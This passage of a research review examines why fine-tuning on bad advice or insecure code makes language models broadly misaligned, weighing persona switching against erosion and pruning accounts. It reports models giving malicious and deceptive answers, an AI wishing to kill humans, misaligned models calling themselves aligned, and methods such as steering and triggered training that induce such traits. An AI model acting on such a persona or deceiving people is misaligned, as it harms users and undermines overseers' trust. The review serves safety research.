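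Nadaf did this for four subjects and kept the four main directions for each. Together, these directions form a subspace. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span two such subspaces, the overlap between them is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert U^{\top}V \rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars with the subscript $F$, once squared, mean the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average overlap between subjects was 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces in the model's 5,120 dimensions. Most of the common part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

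Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance and then intervened on it.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on bad advice | 27.7% | |
| Removing the subspace from activations throughout training | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Adding the subspace to the untouched model | 45.4% at the strongest usable dose | no misalignment with a random direction |
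| Blocking weight updates along the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% without blocking |

The 45.4% result shows that the directions can cause misalignment in a model that has had no bad training. The misalignment rate rose steadily with the dose, from 0.3% to 5.6% to 19.8% to 45.4%, which is better evidence than a result from a single high dose. In the removal experiment, misalignment didn't form when the model could not use the subspace.

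Removing the subspace only after training reduced misalignment by 36%. Either most of the misaligned behaviour reaches the output without passing through the subspace, or removing the subspace at that stage works less well. Once the new character has formed, other parts of the model may therefore carry it too.

In the test that blocked weight updates, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write into the model's internal state and prevented them from learning to write more into the subspace. The block had no effect, possibly because training could still change other parts of the internal state. Those changes could alter the input to later layers, whose original weights could then write into the subspace more strongly. If this happened, training made an existing mechanism more active, which is close to what persona switching claims.

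Editing the weights after training did not work either. In one test, Nadaf edited the matrices so that they could no longer write directly into the subspace. Adding the same dose as before still brought the misalignment back, and about 97% of the direction extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. But Nadaf's three edits all used a similar method, so a better-chosen edit might still succeed. The tests also relied on the probabilities of prepared answers rather than on answers the model wrote freely.

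The most serious problem with the 0.0% misalignment result is that the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, with its score on that narrow task falling from 0.90 to zero. A model that never learns to give bad advice has no bad behaviour to generalise, so the experiment can't distinguish removing a reckless character from removing the ability to act badly at all. The subspace also overlaps with a direction for the ordinary Assistant, though misalignment was still 0.0% when Nadaf left the overlapping part in place.

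Another result suggests that much of the early movement has little to do with bad character. Nadaf measured the cosine similarity between the first training step and the direction that makes prepared misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones. It was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for harmless chat, 0.032 for scrambled insecure-code data, and almost zero for a random direction. Adding an innocent explanation to the insecure code weakened the pull towards misalignment by only about 7%.

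Some general drift therefore seems to accompany any training on real text. This drift fits forgetting better than inference about a character, but it causes little misbehaviour alone. After training on good answers from four subjects, about 1% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27% after the same amount of bad data. For code, however, models trained with the innocent explanation gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained without it (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%). The effect of intent that Nadaf found in the first step did not appear in the finished models' answers.

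These results all come from one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf extracted the subspace after the model's ordinary post-training, so it existed before the bad training but may not have come from pre-training.

### When training uses the persona

Fine-tuning on bad data does not always lead a model to use a persona direction. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with rank-32 LoRA, but only 0.3% of the time when all the weights were updated. In separate LoRA runs, the rate fell as the adapter got larger, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

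Drake and Eberstadt found the persona direction by contrasting activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The shift from LoRA had a cosine similarity with this direction of +0.17 at rank 1 and +0.05 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, it was −0.10. They think a small LoRA addition has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses a bad character the model already has, which takes less capacity. Full fine-tuning can learn the skill directly.

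To test this, they measured how moving along the persona direction affected the loss on insecure code. Before training, the slope was −0.52, meaning that becoming more like the persona helped the model predict the code. The slope was −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was almost zero, so becoming more like the persona no longer helped. The direction also helped with secure code before training, though less, so it isn't purely about insecurity or malice.

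If interference caused the value loss, full fine-tuning should do at least as much damage, because it can overwrite every weight. The opposite result is evidence for persona switching, but only in a narrow case. In the 7B and 14B versions, misalignment did not decline similarly as rank increased. When the 32B model was fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. Wang and colleagues also fully fine-tuned GPT-4o, and insecure code did misalign it. Whether training uses the persona seems to depend on the model and data as well as the method.

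Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether misalignment is just a return to the base model. They measured movement along a second direction, from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. All four fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned model moved strongly back towards the base model (cosines between −0.75 and −0.80), regardless of the method used or whether the code was secure. Only LoRA on insecure code also moved towards the persona. Moving back towards the base model was therefore not enough to make a model malicious. But the test questions were about malice, so this movement may have weakened other values, such as refusal, without affecting the results.

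Two further tests support a causal role for the persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt extracted the direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Because this model had no bad training, the direction must have caused the increase, but the effect was small. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction, or the persona direction from the insecure-code model, made almost no difference.

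It is unclear whether training on different datasets brings out the same persona. Activations vary a lot along some directions in any text, which can make unrelated vectors look similar. After Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, the similarity between the financial and sports personas fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The most similar pair, code and medical advice, reached only 0.27, whereas repeated training on the same code data gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Nadaf, by contrast, found a similarity of 0.90 between the changes caused by medical, financial and sports training, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

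The two studies used models of different sizes. They also measured different things: Nadaf compared the overall shifts in activations that training caused, while Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones within each model. The disagreement matters because switching between two characters requires a direction shared across datasets. If each dataset changes a different direction, the persona-switching account needs many characters and becomes harder to distinguish from damage to several partly related components.

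Steering away from the persona during training can also increase misalignment. In a 7B model trained on bad medical advice, it raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 50% on average over three runs, while random steering reduced it to between 15% and 19%. This is preventative steering in reverse. If the training data require a trait level of 1 and steering subtracts 1, the weights have to learn 2, and that 2 remains when steering stops. Removing a direction doesn't push the weights to compensate, because any amount they add is also removed. This probably explains why Nadaf's method prevented misalignment while subtraction increased it.

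Whether a model adopts a persona can also depend on the prompt. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples with a trigger phrase followed by a bad character's answer, and 500 examples of the same kind of question with no trigger and a good answer. The models showed the bad character's traits after the trigger and stayed close to normal without it. The good examples taught the models when not to use the bad character, but did not erase it.

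### Features that fade

Most of these experiments look for something that bad training adds, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also examined what it removes. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained matched controls on good advice. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the controls almost never did.

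Comparing sparse autoencoder features between each misaligned model and its control cancels out changes caused by the subject matter alone. In all four misaligned models, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active. Features for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment.

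This result is consistent with both explanations, and correlations can't show which is right. Refusal and empathy features fade, which looks like the weakening of particular values that component pruning predicts. Persona switching also predicts some fading, because a villain's weight can increase only if the weight of the Assistant or some other character decreases.

Vetter and colleagues then steered the original models with about 30 selected features each. About a fifth of these caused misalignment. A "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B had the largest effect, producing misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. Random features from the same list of changed features almost never caused coherent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly found that steering with directions taken from narrow fine-tunes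 could cause more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code.

Such high rates show how much misalignment the directions can cause, but not how much each one contributes after fine-tuning. The size of a feature's change during training didn't predict how much misalignment it could cause, and subtracting some of the features that caused the most misalignment failed to correct it.

Adding back features that had faded often worked well. The table shows results for models trained on bad medical advice.

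| Model | Feature added back | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These results show that the later layers still respond to the features, so fine-tuning hasn't destroyed everything needed for good behaviour. They don't show that the earlier layers can still activate the features on their own, because steering supplies the activity directly. They also don't show that losing these features caused the misalignment. Restoring the feature for polite uncertainty removed the misalignment almost completely, but it is hard to believe that the model started giving malicious answers because it had stopped being politely uncertain.

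OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, looked at the GPT-4o features that became less active after training on bad advice. The one that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is especially active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with almost no incoherent answers. But subtracting features of this kind from the original model had only a limited ability to make it misaligned, while the toxic persona feature could be used both to cause misalignment and to reduce it.

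This asymmetry is evidence that lost protections alone don't explain the malicious answers. If weakening the Assistant were enough to cause them, subtracting its features should have produced them. But subtracting one feature at a time leaves the others in place, so losing many at once could still do more harm.

Results on honesty also suggest that the internal features behind a value can survive fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model that gave misaligned answers 41% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, had fallen from 56% to 46%. Steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the score to between 75% and 79% and reduced misaligned answers to between 21% and 24%. The later layers could still use the original honesty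 direction, so training had not removed their ability to respond to it. But steering removed only about half of the misaligned answers, so the change of character involved more than honesty.

### Where the features come from

If the bad characters come from pre-training, some texts should activate their features strongly. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 features that could cause misalignment. They found many descriptions of fictional villains and accounts of domination or abuse. Sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on many subjects. The models' training data are not public, so the search could not identify which texts created the features.

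Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on some of the documents. Training on the raw documents made the matching feature more active for 21 of the 23 features. For a smaller set of features, they rewrote the human-written text as answers to suitable prompts, keeping its content and tone. Training on these answers did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent.

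The result changed when GPT-4o-mini used the documents only as inspiration for new prompts and answers. Gemma 3 27B then gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with less than 10% incoherence. With the same training settings, answers based on random documents caused 4.0% misalignment, so the villainous content accounted for much of the effect. Data based on one Gemma model's features also misaligned the other Gemma model.

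A rise in a persona feature is therefore not always enough to change the Assistant's behaviour. Vetter and colleagues suggest that bad fine-tuning connects an existing character to the assistant role rather than teaching a new one. A villainous answer to a user's question implies that the Assistant is the villain, while a story about a villain only activates the character. This fits persona switching, but the human-written documents also differed from the synthetic answers in style, and many of the models trained on the documents became incoherent. To test the idea properly, people would have to write villainous answers in the style of an assistant.

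## Other readings of the same experiments

A model can give malicious answers after narrow training without having switched from one intact character to another. The training may have undone earlier alignment, or damaged the model's ability to play any character consistently. It may have changed behaviour mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, or affected mechanisms that produce harmful output but don't belong to any particular character. Each explanation has some experimental support, and some are more compatible with persona switching than their proponents suggest.

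### Erosion of earlier alignment

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani argues that training on insecure code undoes the effects of post-training and brings back the base model's behavior, rather than teaching the model to be malicious. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after training on insecure code.

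The main example is an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The base model and the insecure-code model gave this text similar probabilities, while the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower probability. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model favoured continuations such as "help". The other two models spread probability over more words, including "control" and "erase".

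Giordani also measured how far each model's activations lay along the direction from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. The insecure-code model stayed close to the instruction-tuned model in early layers and drifted towards the base model in later ones, but Giordani had no secure-code model for comparison. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar drift in all four of their fine-tunes, including those on secure code, so the drift may occur with fine-tuning in general.

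Giordani also compared gradients from the insecure-code dataset with those from the educational dataset, in which users ask for the same insecure code. The two sets of gradients were often perpendicular or opposed, as if the user's stated purpose reversed what the model learned. But Giordani first subtracted an average from the gradients, which can make nearly aligned gradients point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. If the average covered both datasets, this would explain why an innocent explanation made so little difference to the first training step in Nadaf's experiment.

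Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, describe a more general tendency they call elasticity. When they fine-tuned aligned models further, the models moved back towards the behaviour they had learned in pre-training. Performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once a model had reverted. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data. They conclude, from a theoretical argument based on data compression, that further fine-tuning damages alignment far more than it damages what the model learned in pre-training.

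Elasticity could help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. By itself, it doesn't explain why training on insecure code makes models malicious when training on secure code usually doesn't, since both are further training.

The mixture model from the first section suggests a way to test erosion. If training only moves each character's weight back towards its value in the base model, then

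$$p_k' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_k + \varepsilon\, b_k$$

where $b_k$ is the character's weight in the base model and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of alignment lost. This puts a ceiling on the damage. If the base model gives malicious answers 5% of the time and the aligned model never does, erosion can't raise the rate above 5%. Persona switching has no such ceiling, so a fine-tuned model that is malicious much more often than its own base model would be strong evidence against erosion.

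*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compares misaligned models with their base models on 320 questions about harmful topics. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.30, so the base model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation between questions. In all seven fine-tunes, the typical score also differed significantly from the base model's. A simple return to the base model should have produced a closer match, though base models don't follow instructions well and had to answer in a different format.

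Wang and colleagues answer the erosion account more directly. They repeated their bad-advice training on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had made by filtering refusals and safety-related questions out of the post-training data, then rewarding the model for answering every request. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. With reinforcement learning, a helpful-only version of o3-mini became more misaligned than the safety-trained version, although it had less safety training to lose.

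This reply covers only safety training. The helpful-only GPT-4o had still learned to be an assistant. Before the bad training, only 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, and most of those were of a few kinds, such as recommending suicide to users with ordinary problems. The model therefore still had plenty of good behaviour to lose.

Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised this model's misalignment to as much as three times its original level, but mostly by making it give more of the kinds of misaligned answers it already gave. Fine-tuning on bad advice produced misalignment across the whole test. Erosion explains the first result better than the second, but the stronger objection to it is still Evans's report that base models also became misaligned.

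Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it after training on insecure code (r = −0.60). This fits erosion, since those models had more alignment to lose. Persona switching also predicts this result, because the loss depends on the gap between the Assistant and the villain, and a better Assistant widens that gap. Chance variation would also contribute, since a model that happened to score high before training would tend to score lower afterwards.

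### Characters that become less distinct

Persona switching assumes that training changes how much weight the model gives each character but leaves the characters themselves the same. Costa and Vicente tested this by having models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, the models rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. If training only replaces the Assistant with a villain, the tour guide should answer much as before.

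Instead, the answers became more extreme (at either end of the scale) and less stable. The table shows results for GPT-4o, including a repeat of the experiment with a personality questionnaire.

| Measure | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme answers about morality | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Extreme answers about personality | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Role and moral statement pairs with ratings at least 4 points apart (of 3,000) | 0 | 2 | 109 |

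Training on secure code alone caused more than half of the increase in extreme answers on the moral questionnaire but none of the increase on the personality questionnaire, so the effect of harmless training depends heavily on the test.

Harmless training also caused much of the instability. Costa and Vicente define robustness as one divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers. Across four model families, robustness fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. This means the standard deviation roughly quadrupled after insecure code and rose to about 2.5 times its original value after secure code. Harmless training therefore accounts for most of the damage if measured by robustness, or about half if measured by standard deviation.

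The size of the changes differed more clearly. After fine-tuning on secure code, answers that varied usually moved by one point. After insecure code, about half to three-quarters of the unstable answers moved by two or more. General damage to the models doesn't easily explain this, because insecure code caused no detectable loss on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o still followed instructions perfectly in a simple lookup task.

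Costa and Vicente call the damage "persona-model collapse". They think training on harmful answers from an assistant blurs the concepts the model uses to tell characters apart. The name is slightly misleading, because the characters lose nuance without becoming more alike. The gaps between their average answers grew by 70% on average. Two characters who used to answer 3 and 2 might now answer 5 and 0.

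A defender of persona switching could say that the model sometimes slips out of its assigned role and answers as the villain, which would produce large jumps. This may explain some of the 109 cases. But Costa and Vicente sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely answer, so slips should be common only when two answers are almost equally likely.

The activations provide weaker evidence. In the last layer of Qwen3-235B, the participation ratio for 1,000 assigned characters was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code and about 3.5% lower after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tunes differed by only half a percentage point. Both also badly damaged the model. Its coherence on open questions fell from 99 out of 100 to 46 after secure code and 51 after insecure code. Each result comes from one training run, so the difference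 in the last layer may not be a reliable sign of misalignment.

Costa and Vicente also compared the misaligned models with the original models playing villains, such as a gang enforcer or a cult lieutenant. In these roles, the original models gave low ratings to Care and Fairness, two of the questionnaire's five areas. Without an assigned role, the insecure-code models still rated Care and Fairness highly, and most of them raised their ratings in other areas too, a profile that none of the eight villains matched.

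This is evidence against a switch to those eight villains, but a deceitful character might claim to value care. The models may also have become more inclined to agree with any statement. Reversed items, where agreement means the opposite, could test for this.

A cleaner test would train a model on harmful data while penalizing changes in how it plays other characters. Costa and Vicente suggest a version of this experiment. If the Assistant still became malicious while the tour guide stayed the same, misalignment would not require damage to the other characters. The present results already count against a strict version of persona switching, in which only the weights on the personas change, but they don't show that the other changes cause the malicious answers.

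### Similarity to the training data

Misaligned models behave badly on some prompts and well on others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this unevenness is predictable before training. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and recorded the original model's activations on each. They then measured the distance from each prompt to the average of the training prompts:

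$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h_x, \mu)$$

where $h_x$ is the activation for prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is the training average. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training.

That correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and averaged the harmfulness scores within each group, which removes most of the noise. If they calculated the correlations from these averages, as they seem to have done, a correlation of only about −0.23 across individual prompts could produce −0.73. They also report the result from the best-performing layer for each setting, though the pattern appeared in many layers.

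For medical, financial and sports advice, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts give a model more opportunity to do harm. Insecure code didn't have this overlap, so it provides clearer evidence.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found a similar result without using distance. A statistical model used activations from before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Some of this may reflect how dangerous the questions are, since any villainous persona does more harm when the subject allows it. Training also shifted activations on test prompts in much the same directions as on training prompts, and the match was closer where the two kinds of prompt already overlapped.

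The format of the data matters as well. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and insecure code as advice without changing the content. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that misalignment was very sensitive to minor features of the data. In its experiments, differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to repair misaligned models almost immediately.

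Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. They compared models trained on insecure code with the same models instructed to act evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. The table shows the correlation between a prompt's distance from the insecure-code data and the harmfulness of the answer, this time on 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to act evil | Shown evil examples |
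|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The average for evil instructions is close to zero, but individual results vary widely. In Olmo, telling the model to be evil produced almost the same pattern as training it on insecure code. There is also no clear reason why a model only told to be evil should behave worse near data it never trained on.

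This is good evidence against a global switch that affects every prompt equally, but much weaker evidence against a switch that depends on the prompt, which the mixture model allows. A villain persona that the model learned from coding data may have more weight on prompts that look like code. Prompt similarity would then predict where the villain appears, and persona switching would predict how it behaves. Prompt similarity alone can't predict the behavior, since Su and colleagues produced three different characters by training on different answers to questions from the same subjects.

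Researchers could separate the accounts by measuring several values on prompts both close to the training data and far from it. If a single villain persona causes the losses, its weight may fall with distance from the data, but the ratio of lost honesty to lost care for users should stay about the same. If honesty falls everywhere while care falls only near the training data, a single villain persona is not enough to explain the losses.

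Another result is hard to explain with a single villain persona. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. This may partly explain why Nadaf, who compared only advice datasets, found such similar changes across them.

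Distance also fails to explain some results. Li and colleagues added one or more random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning almost unchanged. The harmfulness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model, and distance predicted almost none of this variation. A direction fitted to the misaligned models' scores on other prompts predicted it better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. The simple distance measure therefore leaves out much of what determines the answer, though similarity in this broader sense may still be the right explanation.

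### Machinery for harmful output

Bad training might also strengthen a mechanism that produces harmful text whichever character the model is playing. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism by finding weights that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and setting them to zero. Pruning about 0.001% of the weights or less made models much less able to give harmful answers, even under attacks designed to get past refusals. The models kept most of their other abilities but refused too often.

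Weights identified using one type of harm, such as malware, also affected unrelated types, such as hate speech. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. These abilities, along with refusal, depended on largely different weights from those used to produce harm. This is some of the better evidence for separate components, but the separation is between stages of handling a harmful request. It doesn't show that honesty is separate from care for users.

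Deleting the weights behind compliance with harmful requests before the bad training only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, though it should have prevented it if both depended on the same weights. Orgad and colleagues then looked for weights that contributed specifically to emergent misalignment. Deleting these before training on bad medical, sports or financial advice greatly reduced misalignment on other subjects, whereas deleting random weights didn't. Deleting weights found with one dataset often also reduced the misalignment caused by another. Emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, which fits the earlier contrast between the jailbroken model and the insecure-code model.

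The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data, which shows that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one when certain weights are missing. This makes the result more informative than Nadaf's removal experiment, in which the model also stopped giving the bad advice. But all three datasets contain advice in a similar format, and such datasets tend to produce similar misalignment directions anyway. Insecure code would have been a harder test of whether the weights are shared.

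The experiment doesn't show whether the pruned weights represent a bad character, connect that character to the assistant role, or support a general tendency to answer badly. Asking the pruned model to write dialogue for a villain would help distinguish these possibilities. If it couldn't, the weights probably support the villain itself. If it wrote a convincing villain but stayed well behaved as the Assistant, they more likely connect the villain to the assistant role. If they support a general tendency to answer badly, every character should produce less harmful content, including characters with little resemblance to the villain.

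### Whether the new character is consistent

The harmful Qwen models that Weckauff and colleagues trained called themselves misaligned if their training data was medical, financial or sports advice, and aligned if it was insecure code, security advice or legal advice. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

Llama models in the first group chose the description of a misaligned AI 76% to 95% of the time, while those in the second group chose the aligned description 86% to 99% of the time. Models in the first group recognised their own very harmful answers 67% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% to 41% for the second group.

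The self-descriptions in the second group had partly shifted. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the Qwen models in that group rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The forced choice between two descriptions does not show this shift.

Further training could change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. Weckauff and colleagues trained models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, then on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on bad advice alone, but they gave harmful answers about as often. When the consciousness data came second, both measures fell. Examples in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so the claim of consciousness probably didn't cause the reduction. Both datasets may have strengthened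 the ordinary Assistant by having it talk about itself as an AI.

The cause of the split between datasets is unknown. The three datasets that produced self-described misalignment all came from the same earlier study, so the split may reflect how those researchers wrote the data more than it reflects the subject matter. Rewriting all six datasets in one style would test this.

Persona switching could explain any harmful model that calls itself aligned by saying that the model has become a deceitful or self-deceived villain. Researchers could test this explanation by having the original model play such villains and complete the same tasks. If the explanation is right, at least one villain should reproduce the whole pattern, including the harmful answers, the favourable self-description and the failure to recognise its own worst replies. If none does, behaviour and self-description are probably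 changing separately, which is closer to what component pruning predicts.

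## Which values change together and which hold

EMERGE is relevant to two of the earlier predictions, that a persona switch would make values fall together and that pruning would make them fade through disuse. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with between 4 and 70 billion weights, on each of thirteen bad datasets, which ranged from insecure code and wrong legal advice to openly evil answers. They then measured eight behaviours in each of the 104 resulting models.

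The evaluation excludes every test item on a subject that the training data covered, so it measures only what spread beyond that data. A model trained on insecure code, for instance, wasn't tested on requests to write malware. Two of the datasets teach sycophancy or hallucination directly, so the average for each leaves out the behaviour that dataset teaches.

### How far each value fell

Domingues and colleagues report each loss as a fraction of the model's good behaviour before fine-tuning. Gemma-3-12B, for example, initially gave deceptive answers in 40.1% of the deception tests, so its good rate was 59.9%. After fine-tuning, the deceptive share rose by an average of 35.3 percentage points over the thirteen datasets, which is a loss of 0.59 (35.3 / 59.9).

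The table shows averages over all eight models. "Good data" refers to the matched controls. The second and third columns are simple averages of the individual models' figures.

| Behaviour | Bad answers before | Rise after bad data (points) | Loss after bad data | Loss after good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 54% | 21 | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 29% | 19 | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 9% | 21 | 0.236 | −0.007 |
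| Anti-human sentiment | 0.1% | 23 | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 1% | 21 | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 6% | 16 | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 23% | 11 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Weapons-related content (CBRN) | 6% | 5 | 0.042 | −0.021 |

Deception has by far the largest loss in this unit, but in percentage points it rose about as much as discrimination and abusive content. Its loss looks twice as large because the original models already gave deceptive answers in more than half of these tests, so they had less good behaviour to lose. The figures therefore don't show that honesty is the most fragile of the eight values.

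The loss on CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) is small in either unit. Persona switching could explain this if the villainous persona still refuses to help with weapons, and component pruning could explain it if the components behind that refusal are harder to damage. A more mundane explanation is that the models lacked the knowledge to give dangerous answers. About three-quarters of the CBRN items are technical questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, and a model that answers them incorrectly may do little harm.

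Domingues and colleagues didn't score the original models playing villains, so the ranking in the table can't show whether the values that fell furthest were the ones on which a villain differs most from the Assistant.

### One common factor

The losses move together. The participation ratio for the eight behaviours was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when Domingues and colleagues shuffled the behaviour labels to remove any real connection. A single component accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours got worse along it. Using raw percentage points instead of normalised losses gave nearly the same ratio, 1.67.

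This is what persona switching predicts, but the calculation mostly compares models with one another. Before computing the ratio, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile. If bad medical advice caused an average deception loss of 0.5 and one model lost 0.7, only the extra 0.2 counted. The remaining variation largely reflects how easily each model is damaged, which differs widely. Ministral-3-14B had an average loss of 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B had 0.001.

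Component pruning could produce the same pattern, because a model that is easier to damage will lose more of every value even if each value has its own mechanism. The low ratio is good evidence that some models are more susceptible than others on every value, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside any one model.

A general loss of capability probably doesn't explain why the values change together. The bad fine-tunes lost only 1.4 points on average on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, while the controls gained 0.1. Fine-tunes that lost more capability had only slightly larger losses in truthfulness and the three other behaviours that have reference answers. Ministral is a partial exception, since the most damaged model also lost 6.7 points of capability. But capability tests wouldn't detect damage confined to alignment.

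A better test would subtract each model's average instead, which would leave the differences between datasets. If a single villain persona is responsible, a model's losses should keep the same ratios whether it trained on insecure code or bad legal advice. The published results by dataset give some hints that they don't. Deception had the largest loss for only nine of the thirteen datasets. Models with larger overall losses also tended to have larger deception losses after training on wrong science answers (rank correlation 0.90), but not after training on insecure code (−0.19).

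Each of those correlations is based on only eight models, and the subject filter removed several behaviours from some datasets. Still, the correlations are easier to explain with several villain personas than with one, and so are the different activation directions that other researchers found for code and advice.

### Values that move on their own

Deception and CBRN were the least related to the common factor. The second component explained 9.8% of the variation and mostly reflected deception, while the third explained 4.1% and mostly reflected CBRN.

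Gemma-4-31B is the clearest example of one value changing while the others mostly hold. Its deception loss was 0.425, while none of its other losses exceeded 0.066. The contrast is smaller in percentage points, with deception up 12, anti-human sentiment up 7 and hallucination almost unchanged, but it still looks more like the loss of one value than a change of character. Persona switching could explain this result only if the model had adopted a character who lies more than the Assistant but otherwise behaves much like it.

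However, deception and CBRN are also among the behaviours that the judge models assess least reliably. Domingues and colleagues compared the judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average over all eight behaviours was about 0.6 for each judge, but deception scored 0.44 for one and 0.36 for the other, and CBRN scored 0.30 for both, with a margin of error that included zero. These figures are rough because they come from one annotator and about 22 answers per behaviour. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of answers. But if a judge misclassifies one model's answers more often than another's because of their style, deception will appear to change independently of the other behaviours when it doesn't.

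A second problem with the deception items is that they come from MASK, which puts the model in a scenario that pressures it to deny a fact. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that such role-play tests blur the line between deceiving someone and following instructions. That could explain why the original models "deceived" so often. Gemma-4-31B may have become less honest, or it may just have become more willing to stay in its assigned role.

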